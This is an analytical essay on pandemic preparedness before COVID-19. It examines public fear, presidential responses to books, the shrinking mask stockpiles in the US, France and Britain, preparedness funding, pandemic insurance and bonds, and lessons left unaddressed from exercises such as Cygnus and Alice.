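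The fictional diseases were also far deadlier than COVID-19, which killed around 1% of those infected. The virus in *Contagion* kills at least a quarter of the people who catch it, the one in *Outbreak* kills nearly all of them, and the flu in *Station Eleven* ends civilisation within weeks. Someone who knew pandemics from films might reasonably have concluded from the early reports from Wuhan that this was something less than a pandemic. No survey tests whether many people reasoned this way, but if they did, it would help explain how a society so familiar with pandemic stories could dismiss the virus as "just like the flu".

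### Clinton and "The Cobra Event"

Fiction can matter without frightening the public if it reaches someone in power. In 1997 Richard Preston, who had written a bestseller about Ebola, published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a man who releases an engineered virus in New York. The virus combines features of smallpox and the common cold, and makes its victims chew their own flesh. President Bill Clinton read the novel and was worried enough to ask government experts whether such an attack was possible.

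In April 1998 Clinton and members of his cabinet met scientists and emergency planners at the White House to discuss the danger. On 22 May, in a speech at the Naval Academy, he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians. Congress provided $51 million that autumn to start the reserve. It opened in 1999 as the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile and later became the Strategic National Stockpile, whose supply of masks was far too small in 2020.

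Critics complained in 1998 that the government was basing policy on fiction. They had a point, since novelists choose weapons for their effect on readers. A virus that makes people eat themselves is suspenseful, but its appearance in a thriller is no evidence of how likely such an attack is or what would best protect against it. Clinton did, however, ask experts to check the idea before he acted on it, so he did not obviously do worse than a president who learns of a danger from a briefing.

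The complaint also overstates the novel's influence, because the government was worried about biological weapons before Preston's book came out. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had also tried to make biological weapons, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Iraq admitted the same year that it had produced biological weapons. Clinton signed a directive on terrorism that June, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to train American cities to cope with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. The novel probably increased the president's interest and sped up the creation of the stockpile, but the United States would very likely have built one anyway, especially after the anthrax letters of 2001.

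The novel may have had more influence on what officials prepared for. Its villain is a terrorist, and Clinton presented the stockpile as a defence against terrorists. Drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox suit that purpose, but they do nothing against influenza or a coronavirus. Again, the book reinforced a concern officials already had.

### Bush and "The Great Influenza"

George W. Bush was the second president to act on a book, John M. Barry's 2004 history *The Great Influenza*. It describes the 1918 pandemic, including how American officials played down the danger as people were dying. Bush read it at his Texas ranch in the summer of 2005. Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, later recalled that he gave her the book and told her that such a pandemic comes every hundred years and that the country needed a national strategy.

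On 1 November 2005 Bush presented that strategy at the National Institutes of Health and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, about 140 times what it had given Clinton to start the stockpile. Most of the money was for vaccines and antiviral drugs, including a large programme to grow vaccine in cell cultures instead of eggs. Bush warned that if the country waited for a pandemic to appear, it would be too late to prepare.

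Bush had other reasons to act. By November 2005 bird flu had killed about 60 people in south-east Asia. The year before, contamination at a British factory had deprived the United States of about half its expected supply of ordinary flu vaccine. Hurricane Katrina struck at the end of August 2005, shortly after Bush had read the book. His government's response brought him some of the worst criticism of his presidency, and looking unprepared for another disaster would have damaged him further.

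The Senate's votes are the best evidence that the money did not depend on the book. At the end of September, it voted for $3.9 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and in late October, days before Bush made his request, it voted for nearly $8 billion. The House of Representatives still had to agree, but the votes show that many politicians wanted to spend billions of dollars whether or not a history of 1918 had moved the president. Barry's book is a more convincing explanation of Bush's personal commitment, and of why he wanted a plan for the whole government rather than just the health department.

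People remember both books because funding followed them. Presidents read many books and receive many warnings, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that changed nothing, so two successes are weak evidence of how often a frightening book leads to action. In both cases, officials were also already worried about the danger the book described. A much better test would be a book that gave a president a new fear, with no recent attack or outbreak to support it.

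### Who was afraid, and of what

Dan Hendrycks's remark that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" is wrong about what people believed. Most Londoners in 2005 expected a pandemic within ten years, and most Americans in 2016 called infectious disease a major threat. The remark is closer to the truth about how much people thought about pandemics. The Dutch surveys suggest that people can go on believing a disease is terrible while giving it very little attention, and such a belief puts little pressure on a government.

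This evidence does not fit either alternation or division well. Active worry did fade after outbreaks, as alternation predicts, but people did not come to think the diseases harmless. Division requires the public to remain afraid in quiet years, and the surveys show only that people would be afraid if an outbreak came. The people in charge of budgets also felt fear. Clinton and Bush both acted on fairly specific fears, Clinton of an engineered virus and Bush of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Bush asked for billions of dollars when no pandemic had begun.

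Public fear is hardest to judge in the years just before COVID-19. Pew asked Americans about cyberattacks, climate change and China's power in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but Poushter and Fagan give no figures for infectious disease in any of those years. Pew could ask about only so many threats, and there are no comparable figures for terrorism in those years either. But the gap fits the other evidence that even pollsters seldom asked about infectious disease when no outbreak was in the news.

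## What happened to preparedness budgets and stockpiles

By early 2020 the American government's reserve of respirators covered well under 1% of what its own officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The reserve had never been anywhere near large enough. The usual account, that the country bought masks, used them in 2009 and never replaced them, is accurate but leaves out this earlier shortage.

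### The American respirator stock

In 2000, officials planning for terrorist attacks built the Strategic National Stockpile around "push packages", air-cargo containers of drugs and supplies that could reach any part of the United States within 12 hours, according to the National Academies' *The Nation's Medical Countermeasure Stockpile* (2016). This design suits an anthrax attack on one city, because the government can send that city supplies that other places don't need. But in a pandemic, every city needs the same supplies at once, for months.

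In 2006, with money that followed President Bush's pandemic plan, the CDC added 104 million N95 respirators and 52 million simpler face masks to the national stockpile. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (2017), by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, explains that this was only a first step towards closing a large gap. Greg Burel, who ran the stockpile, co-wrote the paper.

When swine flu arrived in 2009, hospitals ordered so many respirators that suppliers fell two to three years behind. The stockpile sent out 85.1 million, the largest deployment in its history. Patel and colleagues say this was three quarters of the stock, which would mean the stock had grown to about 113 million. Depending on which total is right, between 19 and 28 million were left.

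In mid-2009, the trade association for makers of protective equipment urged "immediate action" to restock, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The association's members stood to profit, but state health officials, who did not, gave the same advice in a CDC-funded report in 2010.

According to ProPublica, the Obama administration asked Congress in 2011 for $655 million for the stockpile, about 10% more than the year before. Republicans had just won the House of Representatives on a promise to cut spending. The House proposed $522.5 million and the Senate $561 million, and they settled on $534 million, $121 million less than the request. Denny Rehberg, the Republican who had chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said in 2020 that nobody could have foreseen the need. "You tell me what's going to happen in 2030,"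 he said. But budgeting for a rare hazard requires only a rough estimate of its probability, and the last pandemic had ended the year before his committee met.

The stockpile had 12.6 million N95s left in December 2019, according to an inventory in *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. Figures given for early 2020 are consistent with this. Alex Azar, the health secretary, said there were 12 million, of which as many as 5 million might have expired, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2020). Fortune (2020) reported about 13 million. The health department, HHS (2023), later described a stock of 531 million as 42 times the pre-pandemic level, which also works out at 12.6 million.

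The figure of 30 million refers to surgical masks, which fit loosely and protect the wearer less than N95s. On 3 March 2020, Robert Kadlec, the official in charge of the stockpile, told a Senate committee that the country had about 35 million N95s. The Daily Beast reported that his department then corrected this to 42 million N95s and surgical masks combined. Kadlec also said that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion respirators and, according to FOX 13, that the country had 10% of what it needed. But the 35 million he cited was only 1% of 3.5 billion.

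| | N95 respirators | Share of 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in 2006 | 104 million | 3.0% |
| Sent out in 2009 | 85.1 million | 2.4% |
| In stock in December 2019 | 12.6 million | 0.36% |

The 3.5 billion figure is uncertain. It comes from a model of an influenza pandemic that infects 20% to 30% of the population. *Mask or no mask for COVID-19* gives the model's range as 1.7 to 3.5 billion in the base case, with a maximum of 7.3 billion. Even at 1.7 billion, the 2006 purchase would have covered only 6% of the need, and the 2019 stock 0.7%.

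If hospitals had used 3.5 billion respirators evenly over a year, they would have needed about 9.6 million a day. The 2006 purchase would have lasted 11 days, and the December 2019 stock about 31 hours. "Lapse" is a fair word for the decline in the mask stock, which fell by almost nine tenths. The word is misleading about protection against a severe pandemic, because the country didn't have that in 2006 either. The purchase and later decline look like alternation between alarm and inattention, but even at the height of the alarm the government bought only a small fraction of what it thought it might need.

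### Where the stockpile's money went

The health department kept buying for the stockpile. GAO found that from fiscal 2015 to fiscal 2021 it committed about $4.8 billion to drugs, vaccines and supplies, not counting COVID-19 relief funding. Nearly $3.5 billion of this was to counter anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, was for protective equipment. In the five fiscal years before the pandemic, the department made no commitment above $1 million for protective equipment.

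Officials gave GAO several reasons for the large share that went to anthrax and smallpox. Both had been priorities for years, and several treatments and vaccines already existed for them, whereas there was often little to buy for other threats. These products also expire, an anthrax vaccine after four years and a smallpox pill after seven, so the government has to keep buying them to maintain a large stock. Finally, they have few other buyers. A single manufacturer made four products on which the department spent $1.7 billion, and the US government was its main customer for them. If the government had stopped buying, the production lines might have closed.

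Experts told ProPublica that officials may have given masks low priority because masks had a large commercial market and any hospital could order them in normal times. With a budget of roughly $600 million a year, giving low priority to goods that hospitals could buy themselves made sense for most emergencies. But the 2009 backlog had already shown that this approach fails in a pandemic, when every hospital orders at once and foreign governments may stop exports. Patel and colleagues described both problems in 2017.

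The three main explanations for the empty shelves are the spending caps, the choices of two administrations, and the priority given to drugs that no market would supply. A rough calculation helps to separate them. Respirators normally cost about $1 each before 2020, and Patel and colleagues give a typical shelf life of five years. At those figures, keeping 3.5 billion respirators would cost $700 million a year before storage, more than the stockpile's entire budget. Kadlec told senators in 2020 that the stockpile should hold 300 million, according to a letter published by WisPolitics. Keeping that many would cost $60 million a year, about a tenth of the budget.

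Tight budgets can therefore explain why the government never held enough respirators for a severe pandemic, but not why it held only 12.6 million. The $121 million that Congress withheld in 2011 would have paid to replace every respirator sent out in 2009, though officials might not have spent it on masks. Congress raised the spending caps in 2018 and 2019. In the Trump years it gave the stockpile $1.93 billion, more than the $1.77 billion the president had requested, and officials still bought almost no masks.

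The administrations' requests were also low. GAO found that in most years since 2009 Congress gave the stockpile at least what the president requested. For 2013, with automatic cuts approaching, the Obama administration asked for $486 million, nearly $48 million less than Congress provided the year before. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, told Rehberg that the CDC would prioritise replacing expiring drugs, such as smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments. Under Trump, the health department reorganised the expert group that advised on the stockpile and skipped the legally required annual reviews in 2017, 2018 and 2019. One official told GAO that meeting every recommended quantity would have cost billions more a year. Because officials requested what they thought they could get, the requests are poor evidence of what they thought the country needed.

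The priority for drugs explains the most, because it held under both presidents, whether or not the caps were tight. It is also good evidence that more vivid threats displaced less vivid ones. Masks work against almost any respiratory infection, including many not yet identified, and the department's experts ranked purchases on five criteria that included "flexibility".

A smallpox attack could kill enormous numbers of people, so a large smallpox budget may have been right. GAO's figures also exclude influenza vaccines, which other programmes paid for. Some of the shortage was general, since the stockpile held less than the recommended amount of most products, and in 2015 officials proposed reducing its anthrax vaccine and antibiotics to save money. But it is hard to believe that the best use of $4.8 billion included only $6 million for protective equipment.

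Like the federal stockpile, California's shrank. The state had built up 50 million N95s, half as many as the national stockpile held, and in 2009 decided to distribute up to half of them, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009). Governor Jerry Brown's administration stopped paying to maintain the stockpile in 2011, during a budget crisis, and in 2020 the state was handing out 21 million expired respirators. Hospitals and local health authorities also faced large bills to replace masks that were expiring five years after the 2009 pandemic, according to HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'*.

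### Grants to states and hospitals

Masks are useful only if people distribute and wear them, and in the United States much of that work falls to state health departments and hospitals. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress greatly expanded one federal grant for health departments and created another for hospitals. The table shows both grants in 2020 dollars, adjusted using consumer prices.

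| Grant | Early level | Early level in 2020 dollars | 2020 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local health departments | $940 million (2002) | $1.35 billion | $675 million | −50% |
| Hospitals | $515 million (2004) | $706 million | $276 million | −61% |

How much the hospital grant grew or shrank depends on the starting year. It began in 2002 with only $135 million, about $194 million in 2020 dollars, and by 2020 it had grown by more than 40% after inflation, to about $45,000 per American hospital. Its largest single cut came in 2014, when Congress reduced it by about a third.

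These figures only loosely fit a pattern of alternation. Money for health departments rose after a frightening event and then fell, but it took 18 years to lose half its value. Before the attacks, the CDC had given states well under $100 million a year for this purpose, so much of the increase survived. The grants look more like a programme that Congress kept going without protecting it from inflation. A smaller grant also does not prove that a health department became less capable, because some of the early money bought laboratories and communications equipment that it did not need to replace every year.

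In early 2020 the federal government was planning to cut preparedness spending while asking for emergency money. On 25 February, Health Secretary Alex Azar defended the president's budget for the next year before a Senate committee. Senator Patty Murray pointed out that it would cut public health preparedness and response programmes by $120 million, according to Rev's *HHS Secretary Alex Azar Testifies Before Congress* (2020). The evening before, the White House had asked Congress for $2.5 billion to deal with the coronavirus. In March Congress provided $17 billion for the stockpile, nearly 30 times its usual annual budget.

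### The French masks

France lost most of its mask stockpile even though it had once taken the danger seriously enough to build a far larger one than America's. In 2009 France was building a reserve of 685 million respirators for health workers, while the US stockpile had about 100 million, according to Viscusi (2009). That is more than 30 times as many per person. France also stocked surgical masks in large numbers. The inquiries give somewhat different totals, but the French Senate put the whole reserve at almost 2 billion masks in 2009 and about 100 million in 2019.

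According to the summary of the French Senate inquiry (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet 2020, in *Santé publique*), the stock of FFP2 respirators fell from 700 million to 700,000 between 2011 and 2016. Officials justified this with two documents. In 2011 an expert council recommended that health workers use FFP2 respirators in fewer situations, but it also said explicitly that the state should keep stocking them. In 2013 the office that coordinates national security issued a doctrine stating that employers were responsible for protecting their staff, so hospitals and companies were to decide whether to keep their own masks.

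Neither document told the state to get rid of its stock. The government shifted responsibility for masks to employers without checking whether they were building their own stocks. A French National Assembly report called the interpretation that excluded health workers from the state's reserve debatable.

The surgical masks lasted longer, and at the end of 2017 there were still 754 million, many of them more than ten years old. When the authorities tested them against a quality standard that had come into force in 2014, they judged about 610 million to be below it. In September 2018 François Bourdillon, the head of the public health agency, wrote to the director general of health, Jérôme Salomon. Bourdillon recommended a stock of about a billion masks, on the advice of an expert committee, and warned that 95% of the agency's antiviral drugs had expired, according to testimony to the French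 National Assembly.

Salomon ordered 50 million masks, and another 50 million if the budget allowed. The health minister was not told of the decision to keep such a small stock. Emails that the senators obtained also show that the agency changed the experts' report at Salomon's request before publishing it in 2019. The earlier version had seemed to recommend a "stock" of a billion masks, but the published one mentioned only a "need". By the end of 2019 France had about 100 million masks.

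According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, Bourdillon later said that many of the people involved in the decision did not really believe masks were useful for the general public. After the change of doctrine, the state's masks were meant for the general public, and employers were supposed to supply health workers. Officials who doubted that the public needed masks therefore had little reason to replace the state's.

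Money is a weak excuse. Deroche and colleagues estimate that restoring the stock to a billion surgical masks in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, against €450 million during the crisis. On those figures, buying early was worthwhile if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was above 6%:

€27 million ÷ €450 million = 0.06

The international commission of 2016 had assumed a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, or about 14% over five years. At that rate, the masks were worth buying on budgetary grounds alone, without counting any benefit to the nurses who would wear them. If only severe pandemics cause a worldwide mask shortage, the chance over five years is about 8% on Fan, Jamison and Summers's figures, which is still above the threshold.

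The French case fits none of the three mechanisms neatly. France began losing its respirators soon after the backlash against the government's response to swine flu, as alternation would predict. But most of the surgical masks survived for eight years after that pandemic, until they failed a quality test and a senior official chose not to replace them. No dramatic rival threat took the money. The decisive problem seems to have been that France had divided responsibility so badly that one official could give up most of the reserve without the minister knowing.

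### The British stock

Britain entered the pandemic with two stocks of protective equipment, one for influenza and one built in case it left the European Union without a trade deal. According to the National Audit Office, the central stocks held only about two weeks' worth of most of the equipment that hospitals and care homes turned out to need. They lacked an adequate supply of gowns, although an advisory group had recommended in June 2019 that the government add them.

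In January 2020 the influenza stock held about 26 million FFP3 respirators, which filter more than N95s, and nearly 80% were past their expiry dates. The authorities could test expired respirators and extend their dates, so some were still usable, but nurses who found new labels stuck over old ones were understandably suspicious. The accounting value of the government's emergency medical stocks fell 39% between 2013 and 2019, from £831 million to £506 million. Those values include drugs, so the number of masks may not have fallen by the same proportion.

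The government then had to buy during a worldwide shortage. Between February and July 2020 it spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment, which would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Not all of the extra £10 billion was avoidable, because most of a reserve of 32 billion items would have expired unused if the pandemic had come ten years later. But a few months' supply would have let the government wait for factories to expand before buying more.

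Britain had prepared, but for the wrong disease. It had paid for a large stockpile and had a plan for using it, but both were designed for influenza, and nobody had made sure that the stockpile was fit for a different virus.

### Insurance that companies did not buy

If division fully explained the neglect, companies should have been more careful than governments, because a company loses its own money when its customers stay at home. Companies got a chance to insure against that loss in 2018, when the insurance broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and Metabiota, a San Francisco company that modelled epidemics, launched PathogenRX, a policy that would compensate businesses for income lost in an outbreak. It was aimed at hotels, airlines and other companies that depend on people's willingness to travel and gather.

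Metabiota understood that such losses depend on fear as well as on infections, so it built an index that scored diseases from 0 to 100 by how frightening the public would find them. This was sensible, since fear had emptied South Korea's cinemas in 2015. But although people dreaded a future outbreak, almost nobody bought a policy before COVID-19. Few companies had equivalent cover from elsewhere, because American insurers had excluded losses caused by viruses from most ordinary business policies since 2006, after SARS.

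Wimbledon's organisers were a famous exception. They had reportedly paid about $2 million a year for pandemic cover since SARS, or $34 million over 17 years, and received about $141 million when they cancelled the 2020 tournament. Wimbledon was lucky in its timing, but the price was reasonable even without hindsight. An annual premium of 1.4% of the payout breaks even if a pandemic cancels the tournament once every 70 years, and Fan, Jamison and Summers expected a severe pandemic about once every 63 years.

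The failure of PathogenRX is evidence against division as a complete explanation, because the people who declined to buy it stood to lose a great deal. But it doesn't refute that explanation, because companies have their own version of the politician's problem. A manager who buys insurance lowers this year's profit and may have left before it pays out. Some companies may also have expected the government to rescue them, and Congress did later provide about $800 billion in mostly forgivable loans to small businesses. It may be sensible for a company not to insure against a loss that taxpayers will cover, even if that leaves the country worse prepared.

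### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Investors were much more willing to sell protection against pandemics than companies were to buy it. In 2017 the World Bank issued $320 million of "pandemic bonds" to raise emergency money for the poorest countries. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The safer class of bond, which covered influenza and coronaviruses, paid 6.5 percentage points above the usual market rate. The riskier class also covered Ebola and several other diseases and paid 11.1 points above the market rate. Investors offered to buy about twice as many bonds as the Bank had for sale. The bonds and similar contracts called swaps provided $425 million of cover, and rich countries, mainly Japan and Germany, paid the premiums.

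The bonds' payout conditions had to be precise enough for investors to price the risk, which made them slow to be met and sometimes perverse. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. For a coronavirus, the bonds could pay only if cases were still growing at least 12 weeks after the outbreak began. COVID-19 met the conditions at the end of March 2020, two months after the WHO declared an international emergency.

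The bonds and swaps then paid out about $196 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 countries. Each received an average of about $3 million, while the pandemic was costing the world trillions. A cash reserve could have reached those countries in January, when they might have used it to find and isolate the first cases. In July 2020 the Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

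## What pandemic plans and exercises found, and what they missed

Officials kept holding pandemic exercises in Britain until 2018 and in the United States until August 2019, but the work that was supposed to follow them lapsed.

Hallett lists 14 key exercises in the UK between 2003 and 2018. Six were about pandemic influenza and six about coronaviruses: three on SARS, two on MERS and one on a fictional new virus. The other two dealt with Ebola and with dangerous infections in general. Officials did practise for coronaviruses, then, but on a small scale. More than 5,000 people took part in Winter Willow, an influenza exercise in 2007, and more than 950 in Cygnus in 2016. Alice, a coronavirus exercise also in 2016, had 32 participants and a scenario with 50 patients. None of the 14 exercises simulated a new disease other than influenza spreading through the whole country, so nobody rehearsed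 mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

The exercises also repeatedly found the same problems. In June 2003, officials in the earliest exercise, Shipshape, considered how south-west England and Wales would cope with SARS. They found weaknesses in contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and planning for care homes, all of which were problems again in 2020.

### Cygnus

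Officials began planning Cygnus in 2014, paused to deal with Ebola and resumed in December 2015, according to Public Health England (2023), the agency that ran the exercise. The exercise took place from 18 to 20 October 2016 and centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, Britain was in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Participants came from the Department of Health, 12 other departments, the devolved governments, the health service and six prisons. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, through which councils, emergency services and hospitals plan together, took part.

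The exercise report listed 22 detailed lessons. Its main finding was that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for "the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Participants had relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the written plans. Hospitals, care services and those responsible for handling the dead could not expand fast enough. The health service proposed to free beds by moving patients into social care, but social care would have needed much more support to take them.

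The Cygnus scenario began in week seven, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. The exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2020).

In February 2017, ministers discussed pandemic influenza at a National Security Council subcommittee attended by the prime minister, Theresa May. Nobody brought up the main finding of Cygnus. The ministers agreed that officials should plan for pandemics with different characteristics, look at more radical ways of controlling transmission, and consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home. All three tasks would have been useful in 2020, but a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left them out of the work plan it drew up that April. The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet for a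 year from November 2018.

By June 2020, after more than three and a half years, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had drafted emergency legislation, which became the basis of the law that Parliament rushed through in March 2020, and done some of the work on managing excess deaths. They had not finished planning how hospitals and care services would find extra capacity. Scotland did better, with eight of the 22 incomplete when the pandemic struck.

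The health department's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* sounds more favourable, stating that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". This is consistent with the inquiry's count, because officials can take an action forward for years without completing it. Hallett complains that officials used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished work. For example, they said in 2018 and again in 2019 that the national influenza strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant only a minor update.

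### Staff moved to Brexit planning

One explanation for the delay is Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for a no-deal Brexit. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit responsible for emergencies, paused everything except this work and a few essential activities. In Northern Ireland, officials suspended revisions to their plans for extra hospital capacity throughout 2019. An internal email that November described the state of the region's civil contingencies branch as "dire" and attributed this to years of underinvestment.

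Yellowhammer cannot explain most of the delay, because the work was already late when no-deal planning grew sharply in the months before November 2018. Officials were supposed to finish by early 2018, and in August 2017 the head of the secretariat was already warning that the Department of Health had not committed enough staff. Hallett concludes that officials would have missed their deadline even without no-deal planning.

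The no-deal work also brought some benefits. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that the work had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. These helped once the pandemic began, but they did not replace the unfinished plans for care homes and hospitals.

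The choice is easier to understand given that Brexit, unlike the next pandemic, had a date. Health officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year. On that estimate, the chance of avoiding such a pandemic was 97% during a one-year delay in the work and about 91% during a three-year delay, so each delay could seem reasonable to the person who approved it. Hallett cites at least 32 emergencies since 2009 for which the Cabinet Office had moved staff from other work, so there was usually something more urgent to do.

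### Alice

In 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East set off a large outbreak of MERS in South Korean hospitals. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, wanted to know how the English health system would cope with a similar outbreak. She invited participants to a one-day exercise, held in Westminster on 15 February 2016, on an outbreak with "a number of infected patients requiring treatment" (Davies, 2016). Chris Whitty, who later succeeded Davies and advised the government throughout COVID-19, was listed as a participant.

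Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a scenario in which 60 people return to London and Birmingham from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. Ten days later, three of them go to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. Two had been at a large gathering at a London mosque. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

The longest and most heated discussion was about keeping people apart, and it raised much the same questions that ministers had to settle within weeks four years later. Participants wanted to know how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people and whether it had worked. They could not agree on whether Britain should force people to stay in one place or ask them to isolate at home. Some thought compulsory quarantine impractical and legally difficult, while others suggested using hotels. They also discovered that there was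 no systematic way to take samples from people outside hospital, and could not decide whether to check travellers' temperatures at airports.

The participants also worried that the public might remember the 2009 swine flu response as an overreaction and trust official advice less. This is some evidence that a false alarm can make officials more cautious, as the review of the 1976 vaccination programme suggested. However, the worry led only to a call for consistent messages.

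The report ended with 12 actions. Nearly all were to produce a document, such as a briefing on South Korea, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, or answers to frequently asked questions. One was to develop a way to scale up antibody testing for MERS, and another was to create a live database of contacts. In the report's summary table, the column for who was responsible for each action is blank. All 21 people who returned a feedback form agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim.

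Officials completed some of the work. UKHSA (2023), the agency that replaced Public Health England, pointed to published guidance on investigating suspected cases and advising travellers, and said that several actions had been outside its predecessor's remit. But nobody produced the briefing on South Korea or finished the quarantine plan. The Department of Health started a project on how East Asian countries managed quarantine but put it on hold to save staff time, and it was still on hold in 2020.

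These omissions are better evidence of neglect than a lack of stockpiled masks, because a billion masks cost money and eventually expire, whereas a few people could have written a briefing paper on South Korea in a few weeks. The department later acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

The government also kept both exercises from people who could have used their findings. Private care home providers and the nurses' professional body could not learn from Cygnus, and the association of English councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The association did not hear of Alice until 2022, after newspapers had covered it. City AM's *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago* reports that Public Health England at first refused to release details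 of Alice on grounds of national security. Even ministers seem not to have seen the Alice report until December 2020. In PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, a former senior government source gave a different reason for withholding Cygnus, saying that "frankly it would terrify people".

If that was the reason, the secrecy helped to stop dread from leading to preparation. Voters who knew that the health service would break down in a severe pandemic might have pressed ministers to fix it. They might also have been frightened to no purpose, but care home managers, at least, could have used the information.

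### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise was the closest of the three to what happened. The US health department ran it in four stages between January and August 2019, according to slides from the City of Chicago (2019). It began with a discussion among the department's staff, continued with meetings in Illinois and Washington, and ended with a simulation from 13 to 16 August. In the scenario, a bird flu virus called H7N9 had begun to spread from person to person. WordDisk's *Crimson Contagion* adds that 12 states took part, and that in the scenario about 30 tourists brought the virus back from China and the first American outbreak was in Chicago.

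The main simulation was set 47 days into the outbreak, when officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, a draft report from October 2019 also gave figures of 7.7 million people hospitalized and 586,000 dead. That is about one death for every 190 people infected. The scenario was not an extreme worst case, since COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans.

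The draft report found that the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe influenza pandemic and that participants were unsure which agency was responsible for what. The health department also had trouble giving hospitals accurate information. Solving these problems would have helped against a coronavirus too, so the choice of virus mattered less here than in Britain.

According to HuffPost, *The New York Times* reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons of Crimson Contagion. This is weaker evidence of neglect than the British record. HHS's final report, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month doctors diagnosed the first American case of COVID-19. No government could have reorganised its agencies and obtained new money from Congress in the five months after the August simulation.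 A fairer complaint is that officials needed an exercise in 2019 to discover confusion about who was in charge, 14 years after President Bush had asked for a whole-government plan.

### The pandemic that Britain planned for

Hallett's best-known conclusion is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She traces the mistake to how officials assessed risk. For each type of emergency, they described a "reasonable worst case", a challenging but plausible scenario that other officials used for planning. They described two for infectious diseases, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease.

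| Year of assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | New disease: deaths | New disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

The official British death toll from COVID-19, about 226,000, was a little over a quarter of the deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario and more than 1,100 times the number in the scenario for a new disease.

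The figure of 200 came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which infected about 8,000 people worldwide. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that another new disease was likely to appear, but said it could not estimate how likely this was or how bad the disease would be. The Department of Health nevertheless based its scenario on SARS alone.

The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about whether anyone could stop the disease. In 2019 officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control a new disease, so the outbreak in their scenario stayed small. For influenza they left out the effect of countermeasures, which was hard to predict, so the virus infected half the population. Officials planning for small outbreaks thought about tracing and isolation, while those planning for large ones thought about hospital beds and mortuaries, and neither scenario required contact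 tracing on a large scale.

Public Health England's capacity reflected this division. Its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the inquiry that the agency had never planned for mass testing and used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. After Ebola, the health service set up four specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections, normally with two beds each, which was sensible for treating a handful of infected travellers. Between 2008 and 2019, the national risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but did not receive it, and Hallett doubts that it ever existed.

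For pandemics, the government relied on a strategy published in 2011. It was a plan for influenza that officials expected to adapt to other diseases, an approach they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They assumed that half the population would develop symptoms and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. In 2020 the UK had about 67 million people, which gives

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

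They also assumed that containing the virus would almost certainly be impossible, either abroad or once it arrived. The aim was to cope with the consequences, including up to 315,000 additional deaths in the first 15 weeks. People who were well would carry on as normal as far as possible, and the government would rely on voluntary compliance with its advice.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, called this a "flawed doctrine" and told the inquiry that it was a worse mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He is probably right, though he has an obvious interest in blaming a strategy that he inherited and then left in place for a year and a half. Testing, isolation and border checks can slow influenza as well as a coronavirus, but they work less well against a disease that spreads as quickly as flu. A government that had planned to try these measures against influenza would have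 had something to adapt in 2020. Whitty only "half" agreed, because a government also needs a practical plan for when everything else fails, which was the only situation Britain had planned for.

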